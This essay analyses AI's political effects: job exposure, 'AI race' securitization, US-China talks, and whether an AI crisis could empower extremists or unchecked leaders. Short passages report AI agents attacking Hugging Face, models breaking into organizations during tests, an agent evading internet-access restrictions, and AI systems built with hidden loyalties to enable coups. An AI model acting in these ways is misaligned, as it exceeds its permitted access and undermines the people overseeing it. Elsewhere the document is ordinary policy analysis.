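AI might turn some of these winners into losers. In 2023 the Pew Research Center estimated that 27% of American workers with a university degree were in the jobs most exposed to AI, compared with 12% of those who had only finished high school. "Exposed" means that AI could do or assist with important parts of the job, which could make the worker redundant or more productive.

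The most detailed evidence on actual job losses comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. Using its records up to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no sign of widespread job losses. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

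The 19% is relative to employment of young people in less exposed occupations. If their employment in those occupations had grown by 10%, it would have fallen by about 11% in the exposed ones (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89). If it had grown by 25%, employment in the exposed occupations would have risen by about 1%.

The gap has widened since November 2025, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it at 16%. That edition of their paper also found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work rather than helping people do it, and that pay had changed much less than employment.

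The main dispute is over whether AI caused the gap. Economists at Google attributed it to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, but that those effects began in 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of November that year, while American interest rates had been rising since March.

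Brynjolfsson and his co-authors answer part of this objection by controlling for shocks to each firm. Their method removes the effect of expensive credit if it makes a company hire fewer people of every kind, but not if it makes the company cut junior programmers first because their work takes longer to bring in money. The results also hold when they exclude technology firms, which had hired heavily during the pandemic.

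However, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and found that chatbots had practically no effect on earnings or working hours. Their data end in 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks by themselves, so the result may no longer hold.

### How exposed workers might vote

It is too early to estimate AI's effect on votes as researchers have done for robots. Those researchers could use two decades of elections, whereas many countries have held only one or two national elections since ChatGPT appeared. Simply comparing the votes of workers who are more and less exposed to AI would also be misleading, because graduates are more likely than others to have exposed jobs and less likely to vote for the radical right. Exposed workers would therefore appear less drawn to the radical right even if AI were pushing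 some of them towards it.

Kurer's findings suggest that support for the radical right is more likely to grow among workers who still have jobs. A 45-year-old accountant whose firm stops hiring trainees may fear for her own position, and she has more status to lose than the graduates who were never hired. But she may be less drawn to the radical right than a machinist would be, because its nativism and traditional values appeal less to graduates. The American response to Chinese imports shows that the same economic shock can strengthen both the left and the right, and young graduates in cities might well move left.

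The electoral effect also depends on where the affected workers live. Robots and imports hit manufacturing areas, several of which were in closely contested states. Many AI-exposed workers live in large cities that already vote heavily for the left, so in countries with single-member districts even a big shift in their votes might change few seats.

Workers exposed to AI include office clerks as well as well-paid graduates. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, whose work is cited in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, estimate that about six million Americans combine high exposure with few savings, few transferable skills or other obstacles to finding new work. Most are women in clerical and administrative jobs. These jobs resemble the routine office work that Kurer studied, but women have generally been less likely than men to vote for the radical right.

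Warning people about automation may not change their politics. In three survey experiments conducted before ChatGPT's release, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation. They became more convinced that it threatened jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade stayed the same. Reading a few paragraphs in a survey is a much weaker prompt than watching colleagues lose their jobs, so the experiments don't rule out a political reaction later.

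Public unease about AI is already widespread, though it isn't clearly associated with any one party. In a Pew survey of June 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried. Bernie Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley have both warned of mass job losses, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

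Voters may first punish whoever holds office locally. Republicans held all five seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity companies until Democrats won two of them in November 2025. The campaign was mainly about rising electricity bills, which many voters blamed on the data centres that run AI.

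## Describing AI as a national security race

AI could change politics long before many people lose their jobs to it. If leaders persuade the public that their country is in a race for survival with a foreign rival, they might gain the support and powers that governments often gain after an attack, without an attack taking place. One reason for doubt is that Mueller tied rallies in public support to sudden, specific events, and a race is gradual. But leaders could use a race to justify exceptional powers for much longer than they could use a bombing, since nobody can say when the race is over.

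### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually one with authority, makes a "securitizing move" by claiming that something threatens the survival of a state, a people or something else of great value. The issue is securitized only if the audience accepts the claim. The audience will then tolerate measures that break the normal rules, such as secrecy, conscription or limits on rights.

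The theory leaves open whether the threat is real. The three scholars generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, because people who think their survival is at stake stop weighing the drawbacks of what they do. The process resembles Moffitt's account of how populists turn a failure into a crisis, except that the one declaring the threat is more often a government.

The table applies the theory to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which opens with the claim that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

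| Element | In the AI Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Donald Trump and his advisers |
| Threat | A rival, above all China, overtakes the United States in AI |
| Audience | Congress, state governments, companies and voters |
| Measures | Fewer rules, faster building of data centres, more military purchases, pressure on states not to regulate AI |

The plan fits the theory only partly. A country can lose its dominance and survive, and the government could defend most of these measures on economic grounds. The pressure on states comes closest to an exceptional measure, because it would set aside laws passed by elected legislatures.

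The measures are poor evidence that the audience accepted the threat, since the government may have wanted them anyway. Better evidence would be legislators who had opposed a measure, then voted for it and gave the race as their reason. In the summer of 2025, however, the Senate almost unanimously rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws, even though, according to Lawfare, its supporters had run advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". That December, Trump pursued the same goal without Congress by signing an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

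Some opponents of the ban agreed that the United States is in an AI race with China but drew a different conclusion. The conservative Heritage Foundation argues in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* that the United States needs rules to win, because Americans will use AI only if they trust it, while China can order its people to use it.

### Race talk and actual races

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of running one. Talk alone can make caution look like weakness and may frighten a rival into starting a race. An actual race also gives developers a reason to neglect safety and raises the risk of war. They also warned that the winner could gain power that nobody else can check.

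If China is not racing, the United States could avoid much of the danger by describing its position differently. Otherwise, it has to negotiate with China or stay ahead of it.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that China was not in the race Americans described. He wrote that the story of a contest with China for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). He thinks the real race to build AI with general human abilities is mainly between American companies.

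Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, gives the evidence in more detail. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through existing industries and mentions neither artificial general intelligence (AGI) nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits China only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

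Published plans are weak evidence about secret military programmes, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies do say they want to build AGI. But American officials have not agreed on what the race is about either, and have used it to justify opposite policies. Officials under Joe Biden feared that whoever built AGI first would dominate permanently, so they restricted China's access to advanced chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time of the Action Plan, defined winning as having the world run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad.

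Many of those who describe AI as a national security race also stand to gain from that description. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". California's governor vetoed the bill, mainly on other grounds, and signed a milder AI safety law a year later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that appeals to a race with China turn a choice between many reasonable rules into a yes-or-no question about national survival.

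A warning about a race can be true even if the speaker has a financial interest in it, but it can also exaggerate the threat. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy accused the Republican administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States was in fact well ahead. The episode also shows that talk of a race can help an opposition as easily as a government, since the opposition can accuse the government of losing.

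### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential argument for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up so much that a lead of months could become an overwhelming military advantage. He warned that if the Chinese Communist Party gained that lead, it could secure its rule and impose its will abroad. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", a much clearer claim about survival than the Action Plan makes.

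Aschenbrenner argued that even if China is not racing now, it could start late and still catch up, because it can build power stations quickly and steal American companies' finished models. An American pause would then give the lead to a government that voters cannot remove. He also argued that a lead makes AI safer, because a country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, can spend some of that time checking whether its systems are under control.

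In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to acquire AGI.

Critics in Lawfare reply that AI knowledge spreads and rivals quickly copy new methods, so a country that moves faster also helps the others advance, and it never reaches a point where it can safely stop. Aschenbrenner would answer that the government should lock down the laboratories and eventually take charge of the work. That answer is consistent, but it makes the case for racing also a case for exceptional powers over private companies. A lead also makes people safer only if the leader is prepared to slow down and use it, which will be hard for a government that has told its citizens they are racing for survival.

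*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, takes a position between the two camps. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and Schmidt is a former head of Google. Wang ran the data company Scale AI and had told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement two months earlier that "America Must Win the AI War". The three agree with Aschenbrenner that the rivalry is real and that superintelligence could decide it. But they reject a Manhattan Project, arguing that China would fear being dominated and try to sabotage the project first, by stealing its secrets, hacking its systems or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres.

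They think this threat could keep the peace by discouraging any country from trying to pull far ahead, and they call the resulting balance "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also propose keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and investing in American chip-making and weapons. The strategy's main weakness is that it requires states to know how far their rivals have got, and a breakthrough in training methods, unlike a missile silo, doesn't show up on satellite photographs. A government that guesses wrong could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The strategy avoids an all-out race, but it still treats AI as a matter of survival and would normalize sabotage as an exceptional measure.

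### What race talk does to public opinion

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 respondents rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10, including 37% who gave it a 10. In a similar Pew Research Center survey a year later (2026), 22% said American leadership was not too important or not important at all.

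These questions did not mention any trade-off. In Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Change Research works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients, so a poll by another firm would help check the result. If it is right, Americans have accepted the threat but not the looser rules usually proposed in response. In the seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), support for regulating AI was highest in Britain and the two countries said to be racing, China and the United States.

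The most relevant test of whether race talk changes opinions, which polls cannot show, is an experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report on American attitudes. Some respondents read an article saying that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking. A control group read no article. All respondents then rated one statement supporting more military AI and another supporting cooperation with China.

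The article about staying ahead of China barely changed either answer. The Musk article reduced support for more military spending by 27%, while the Hawking article had little effect. Many people saw no conflict between the two policies, and answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05.

Race talk may still have an effect. Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The comparison therefore measures only what a call to win adds once people have already heard about a race. The survey also took place before ChatGPT was released, when few people had strong views on AI.

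In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded some Chinese internet users of the competition in AI or of American sanctions on Chinese technology firms, and compared them with users who received no reminder. Thinking about the conflict made people more willing to share personal data. This fits securitization theory on a small scale, because people became more willing to give up some privacy when they thought about a foreign rival. Whether Americans would respond in the same way is unknown. *International economic relations and American support for antitrust policy* found evidence in a survey experiment that Americans consider foreign competition when they judge policies towards large firms, but it did not study AI safety rules.

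There is little sign so far that describing AI as a race wins votes for the government. Republicans suffered setbacks in the November 2026 midterms after Trump had promised for nearly two years to win the race. This is weak evidence, since a president's party usually loses seats in midterms and voters had many other concerns. Describing AI as a race may do more to increase hostility towards a minority. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) examines anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in discussions of an AI arms race, though studying rhetoric cannot show how many people it persuades.

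### Government pressure on AI companies

The American government can already use security powers on AI companies without declaring a new emergency. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In 2023 Biden issued an order under the act that made companies report safety tests of their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

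In February 2026 his administration, through Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the same act to compel the AI company Anthropic to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label the government normally keeps for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

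Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

This dispute is the clearest example of an exceptional measure in American AI policy, and the government used that measure against an American company. It did not need a new wave of public fear to do so. The powers and the contracts already existed, but control of them changed between 2023 and 2026. No theory about voters fits this as well as the view that elites and institutions decide what comes of a crisis.

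### From rivalry to talks

Security fears have also brought the American and Chinese governments together. They first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level near San Francisco in 2023, and sent delegations to Switzerland the next year. The Americans wanted to talk about AI escaping human control, but the Chinese treated this as an academic worry and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally suspects that any American proposal for limits is a trap. Even so, in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

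The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing talks with China until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Alarm in Washington and Beijing revived the idea of an emergency channel. In May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to hold talks on AI between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

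In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI. Worrying incidents had already occurred by then, including an attack in July by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

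Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. The channel would therefore require some domestic regulation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the relationship can support, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

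Security language seems to lead to a race when the speaker calls China the threat, since the obvious response is to move faster. It seems to lead to talks when the threat is an AI system that nobody controls, because the United States and China share that problem. But the talks between them don't prove that fear of AI was enough to bring the two governments together. Both were also trying to preserve a truce in their trade war, and Trump and Xi had other reasons for meeting three times in 2026.

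The same person sometimes gives both descriptions of the threat. After the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to the Chinese account of the meeting, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding.

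Trump has also not accepted limits on the technology itself. In September he had ruled out slowing AI, even as companies paused some of their own work, and in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. He called it "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to watch it". Three days later Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control to superintelligence if researchers stayed on their default path. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She too was invoking survival to justify an exceptional measure, but hers would restrict the companies.

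On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce was set to expire in January.

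## Whether an AI crisis would radicalize those who control AI

Most research on crises and extremism measures votes, but a few hundred people may make the most important decisions about advanced AI. They include heads of government, senior officials in the security services and executives of a handful of companies. A crisis could radicalize millions of voters without changing who controls AI, or it could change the people in control while most voters stay calm.

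The fear that a crisis would put advanced AI in extremist hands depends on four premises:

1. The AI transition, the period in which AI systems take over much of the work and decision-making that people do now, brings a severe crisis.
2. The crisis radicalizes voters or leaders.
3. The people it radicalizes hold power over AI at the decisive time.
4. Their values become locked in, so that nobody can change them later.

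The first premise is plausible but far from certain. AI has not yet caused widespread job losses, and change that takes decades might never feel like an emergency. But a war over AI or a large cyberattack would immediately be an emergency.

The historical record supports only a weak version of the second premise. Banking crashes have typically added a few points to the far-right vote, and the pandemic at first added none. Anger at a technology can also turn violent without winning votes. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* finds that earlier technologies provoked attacks when people thought the harm fell on them, saw no way of getting redress and could identify who was responsible. It suggests that two incidents in April 2026 may be the start of a similar pattern with AI. But people who attack AI companies do not control AI, so their violence matters to this argument mainly if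 it frightens the people who do.

The third premise could prove true if extremists replaced the people who control AI, or if those people became more extreme themselves. There is also a danger that leaders keep their views but escape the checks on their power. The table shows what each of these three possibilities would mean.

| | Extremists replace them | They harden | They escape checks |
|---|---|---|---|
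| Heads of government | An extremist wins office or seizes power | A mainstream leader turns to force or repression | A leader no longer needs the consent of parliament or the army |
| Security services | A new government appoints loyalists | Officials treat critics as enemies | Agencies watch the public with AI that no outsider can inspect |
| Company executives | An extremist government takes over the company | Executives drop safety limits to beat a rival | A few people control systems that no board or regulator understands |

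### Could fanatics take over?

In the February 2026 essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus, writing with Clare Harris, makes a long case for worrying about extremists. They define ideological fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. The most dangerous fanatics have all three, because a Nazi open to evidence might change his mind, and one who refused to use violence would do less harm. Althaus and Harris prefer "fanaticism" to "extremism" because "extremism" usually describes movements on the margins, and they also worry about fanatics who already run a state.

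As part of their case, they counted 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, leaving out accidental famines and pandemics. The ten worst account for 68% of the deaths, and they judge fanaticism to have been a major driver of all but two of those ten, the First World War and the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium.

One critic objected that counting only intentional killings makes this result circular. Althaus replied that people also kill on purpose for resources or strategic gain, so the result could have been different. That is a fair answer, but the result still depends on the essay's judgments about motives. A bigger limitation is that a list of atrocities shows what fanatics do with power but not how often a crisis gives it to them.

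On whether an AI crisis would radicalize those who control AI, Althaus and Harris rely on an analogy with Weimar Germany. They write that rapid transformation creates "fertile ground for extremism" because people look for certainty while institutions collapse. One case shows that this can happen, not that it is likely. In a reply to a reader, Althaus gives a longer list of causes for the Nazis' rise: the Treaty of Versailles, hyperinflation, the Depression, a weak constitution, Nazis and Communists radicalizing each other, and conservatives who thought they could control Hitler. An AI crisis might share only one or two of these.

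Their claim about war has slightly more evidence behind it. They found, in what they call a crude analysis, that more than 70% of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during great-power conflicts or resulted directly from them. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the period they count as conflict, since the Cold War alone lasted four decades. They also point out that most fanatics who came to power, including Lenin and Mao, did so through revolutions or coups, which studies of elections miss.

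Even so, they think fanatics are more likely to die out than to dominate the world. The states they consider clearly fanatical are Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output, while the leading AI companies are American. Fanatics also struggle to form alliances, because they see rival fanatics as enemies and moderates as corrupt. Dogma leads them to make bad decisions and drives talented people abroad, as when Jewish scientists fled Nazi Germany.

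The population and output figures are data, while the other points generalize from well-known cases. There are counterexamples, such as the Soviet Union, which built nuclear weapons partly from stolen designs. These handicaps also take effect slowly, so they offer little protection if fanatics get powerful AI early.

Extremists would find it easier to reach government posts than to take over the leadership of AI companies. A few extra percentage points of the vote matter most to a party that is already close to winning, or whose leader conservatives are willing to put in office, as German conservatives did with Hitler in 1933. The new government could then fill the security services with its own people. Voters don't choose company executives, and even boards can find them hard to remove. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and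 he was back within five days. An extremist government could use more force against executives than a board can.

### Leaders under threat

Mainstream leaders can also adopt harsher policies while in office. George W. Bush spoke of a "humble" foreign policy in his 2000 campaign, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 his administration invaded Iraq and had the CIA waterboard prisoners.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that people, groups and organizations under threat take in less information, leave decisions to fewer people, and fall back on what they have practised most. This can work well when circumstances have changed only a little, but it makes things worse when old habits no longer apply, which is likely in an AI crisis.

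When a group blames a threat on its own failings or doubts that it can win, Staw and his co-authors expected dissent to grow instead and the leadership to become less secure. If a company lost control of its own AI system, for example, employees might start to question the people in charge, whereas the theft of its models by a foreign government might lead executives to unite with officials at home.

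The three researchers based their argument on earlier studies rather than new data, and much of their evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the later research and found that scholars had cited the theory widely but developed it little. They called for research on which threats make people rigid and under what conditions. Some newer experiments support part of the theory. In *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental*, people who felt threatened by a disagreement in their group clung to their first opinions more than people who saw it as a challenge.

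Rigidity differs from extremism, though, since a cautious minister who becomes rigid may remain cautious. It resembles only the first of the three features of fanaticism.

Research on wars deals with heads of government more directly. Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored leaders' messages for how many sides of a problem the leaders recognized and how well they connected them. "The enemy understands only force" would score low. A leader would score higher by writing that the enemy wants both security and prestige, and that offering one might make it easier to refuse the other. They found significantly simpler reasoning in the crises that ended in war (1914 and 1950) than in those that did not (1911, 1948 and 1962). As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

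Five crises is a small sample, but Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977), in *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, found a similar pattern in UN speeches about the Middle East, which generally became simpler in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973. Neither study shows that simple thinking causes war, because a leader who has already decided to fight has little reason to acknowledge the other side's view, especially in public.

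Danger doesn't always make leaders think more simply. Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that Kennedy's officials continued to reason with moderate complexity through even the most dangerous moments. Morrison (2023), in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, found that leaders of three great powers reasoned more simply in crises that began with violence, but with more complexity when they faced grave damage or a threat to their country's existence. Leaders who reasoned more simply also responded more extremely, but that link was no longer significant once Morrison controlled for violence and the gravity of the threat.

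If this applies to AI, a credible warning that a system could destroy a country might make its leaders think harder, while an AI-assisted attack that killed people might make them think less carefully.

In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that common errors of judgment favour hawks, who are quicker to use force. People tend to attribute a rival's actions to hostility and their own to circumstances. They also overestimate their chances of winning and value an offer less when an enemy makes it.

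People also take bad gambles to avoid a certain loss. Suppose a government that is falling behind in AI can accept a loss of 10 or deploy an untested system. The system has a 20% chance of preventing any loss and an 80% chance of causing a loss of 15. The average loss from deploying it is 12, yet many people would take the risk.

There is some historical evidence for the first of these errors. *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) examined British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents from 1914. They exaggerated the language of power in what the other side had said and toned it down in what their own side had said. Winter found a contrasting pattern in American and Soviet newspapers during the Cuban missile crisis.

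One objection to Kahneman and Renshon's list is that some errors favour doves, as when optimism leads a government to trust a rival's promises. Kahneman and Renshon also accepted that hawks are sometimes right, as they were about Hitler. Advisers may not correct a leader's mistakes. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues, tested three of the errors on the list in large experiments and found groups just as prone to them as individuals.

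This research fits presidents and intelligence chiefs better than company executives, because it mostly concerns rivalry between states. Ordinary competition may harden executives even without a crisis. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

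### Leaders without checks

Anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse. In South Korea in 2024, parliament was able to end martial law partly because the security forces hesitated. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing these people's work.

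AI might help one person or a small group take power in several ways. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside a company or a security agency could secretly build AI systems loyal to one person, and those systems might pass that loyalty on to the systems they help create. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself, giving it better plans and weapons than everyone else.

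A coup using AI would not require a fanatic or even a crisis, but a crisis would make one easier by giving leaders a reason to put AI into the army and the police quickly and to keep the details secret. Davidson and his co-authors want companies to train AI not to help with coups, to let auditors look for hidden loyalties, to publish the rules their systems follow, and to share access more widely.

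Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on reasoning about future technology. It also assumes that AI will reliably obey whoever controls it, which even the leading companies could not count on in 2026. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A plotter relying on such a model would be taking a large risk, though better methods of control would help plotters as well as everyone else.

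Some people think unchecked power is a bigger danger than fanaticism. In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one reader pointed to the Mongol conquests and European colonialism, which he thought owed more to military superiority than to ideology. Althaus replied that the values of the powerful matter most, and gave the example of American dominance after 1990, when wars between states were relatively rare. His example shows that great power need not lead to atrocities, but elections and courts still constrained American leaders, so it doesn't show what unchecked power would have led to. Another reader argued that if the United States won the race to superintelligence, a chief executive or a board would have control by default, unless the government stepped in first.

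Government control of AI would not necessarily solve the problem. Anthropic acted as a check on the state in its dispute with the Defense Department, but the government tried to punish the company, which suggests that such a check may not last long.

### Why a temporary surge could matter

After a banking crash, the far right's gains usually fade within about eight years. Hardened policies can also be reversed. Barack Obama banned the CIA's harsh interrogation methods two days after taking office in 2009. But such reversals depend on elections and successors, and under lock-in neither could change anything.

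Suppose that extremists normally have a 5% chance of governing the leading AI power, and that a crisis raises this to 10% for five years. If lock-in were equally likely to happen in any of the next twenty years, there would be a one-in-four chance that it happened during those five years. The crisis would therefore add 5 × 5/20 = 1.25 percentage points to the chance that extremists were in office when lock-in happened. If the AI transition brought both the crisis and lock-in within the same five years, the crisis would add the full 5 points. The same reasoning applies to a rally behind a mainstream leader that lasts only a few months.

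Althaus and Harris note that internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. These are only a few cases, and even Mao's control had limits, since his successors abandoned much of his programme. AI could make revolt harder through surveillance and propaganda, but for a ruler's programme to last, it must also survive the ruler's death. Althaus and Harris suggest that much longer lives or digital copies of human brains might make this possible, which is far more speculative than surveillance and propaganda. A simpler possibility is that AI systems keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions.

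Lock-in could also be limited to part of the world. The essay cites forecasters who give a 74% chance that several powers will share control of advanced AI. In that case, fanatics might permanently control one country while others stayed free.

### Multiplying the premises

An argument that depends on four uncertain premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose someone gives the premises probabilities of 50%, 40%, 20% and 25%. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance that all four are true.

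This calculation is correct only if each figure is the probability of a premise *given that the earlier ones are true*. People often use each premise's overall probability instead, which gives the wrong result when the premises have a common cause. In the next example, also invented, AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and fast progress makes every premise more likely. Averaged over the two cases, the probabilities of the four premises are the same as before.

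| Premise | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A severe crisis | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| It radicalizes people | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| They hold power over AI at the decisive time | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Their values become locked in | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| **All four** | **7.6%** | **0.01%** | **3.8%** |

The overall probability is now 3.8%, almost four times as high as before, although no single premise is considered more likely. Nearly all of the risk comes from fast progress.

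Correlation can also lower the result. If fast progress frightened governments into building stronger checks, the last two premises might be less likely when progress is fast. Swapping their figures between the two columns leaves all the averages unchanged but reduces the overall probability to about 0.4%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a crisis weakens or strengthens the institutions that restrain leaders.

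The calculation also leaves out leaders who escape checks without becoming more radical. The second premise does not apply to them, so the total danger from concentrated power could be larger than any of these results.

### What companies and the government did in 2026

The events of 2026 were a mild test of how the people who control AI behave when it alarms them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into three organizations during badly configured tests, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, an OpenAI agent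 got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company announced a much wider pause.

These companies changed what they were doing, which is some evidence against hardening. But the danger came from their own systems, and Staw and his co-authors expected less rigidity in such cases. The executives also had self-interested reasons to be careful, since regulators, a Senate committee chairman or individual senators could make trouble for a company that looked reckless. The competition continued despite the pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers less than a week after restarting its largest run.

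On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace of development, and for international cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators regardless of what other companies did, and that Altman promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

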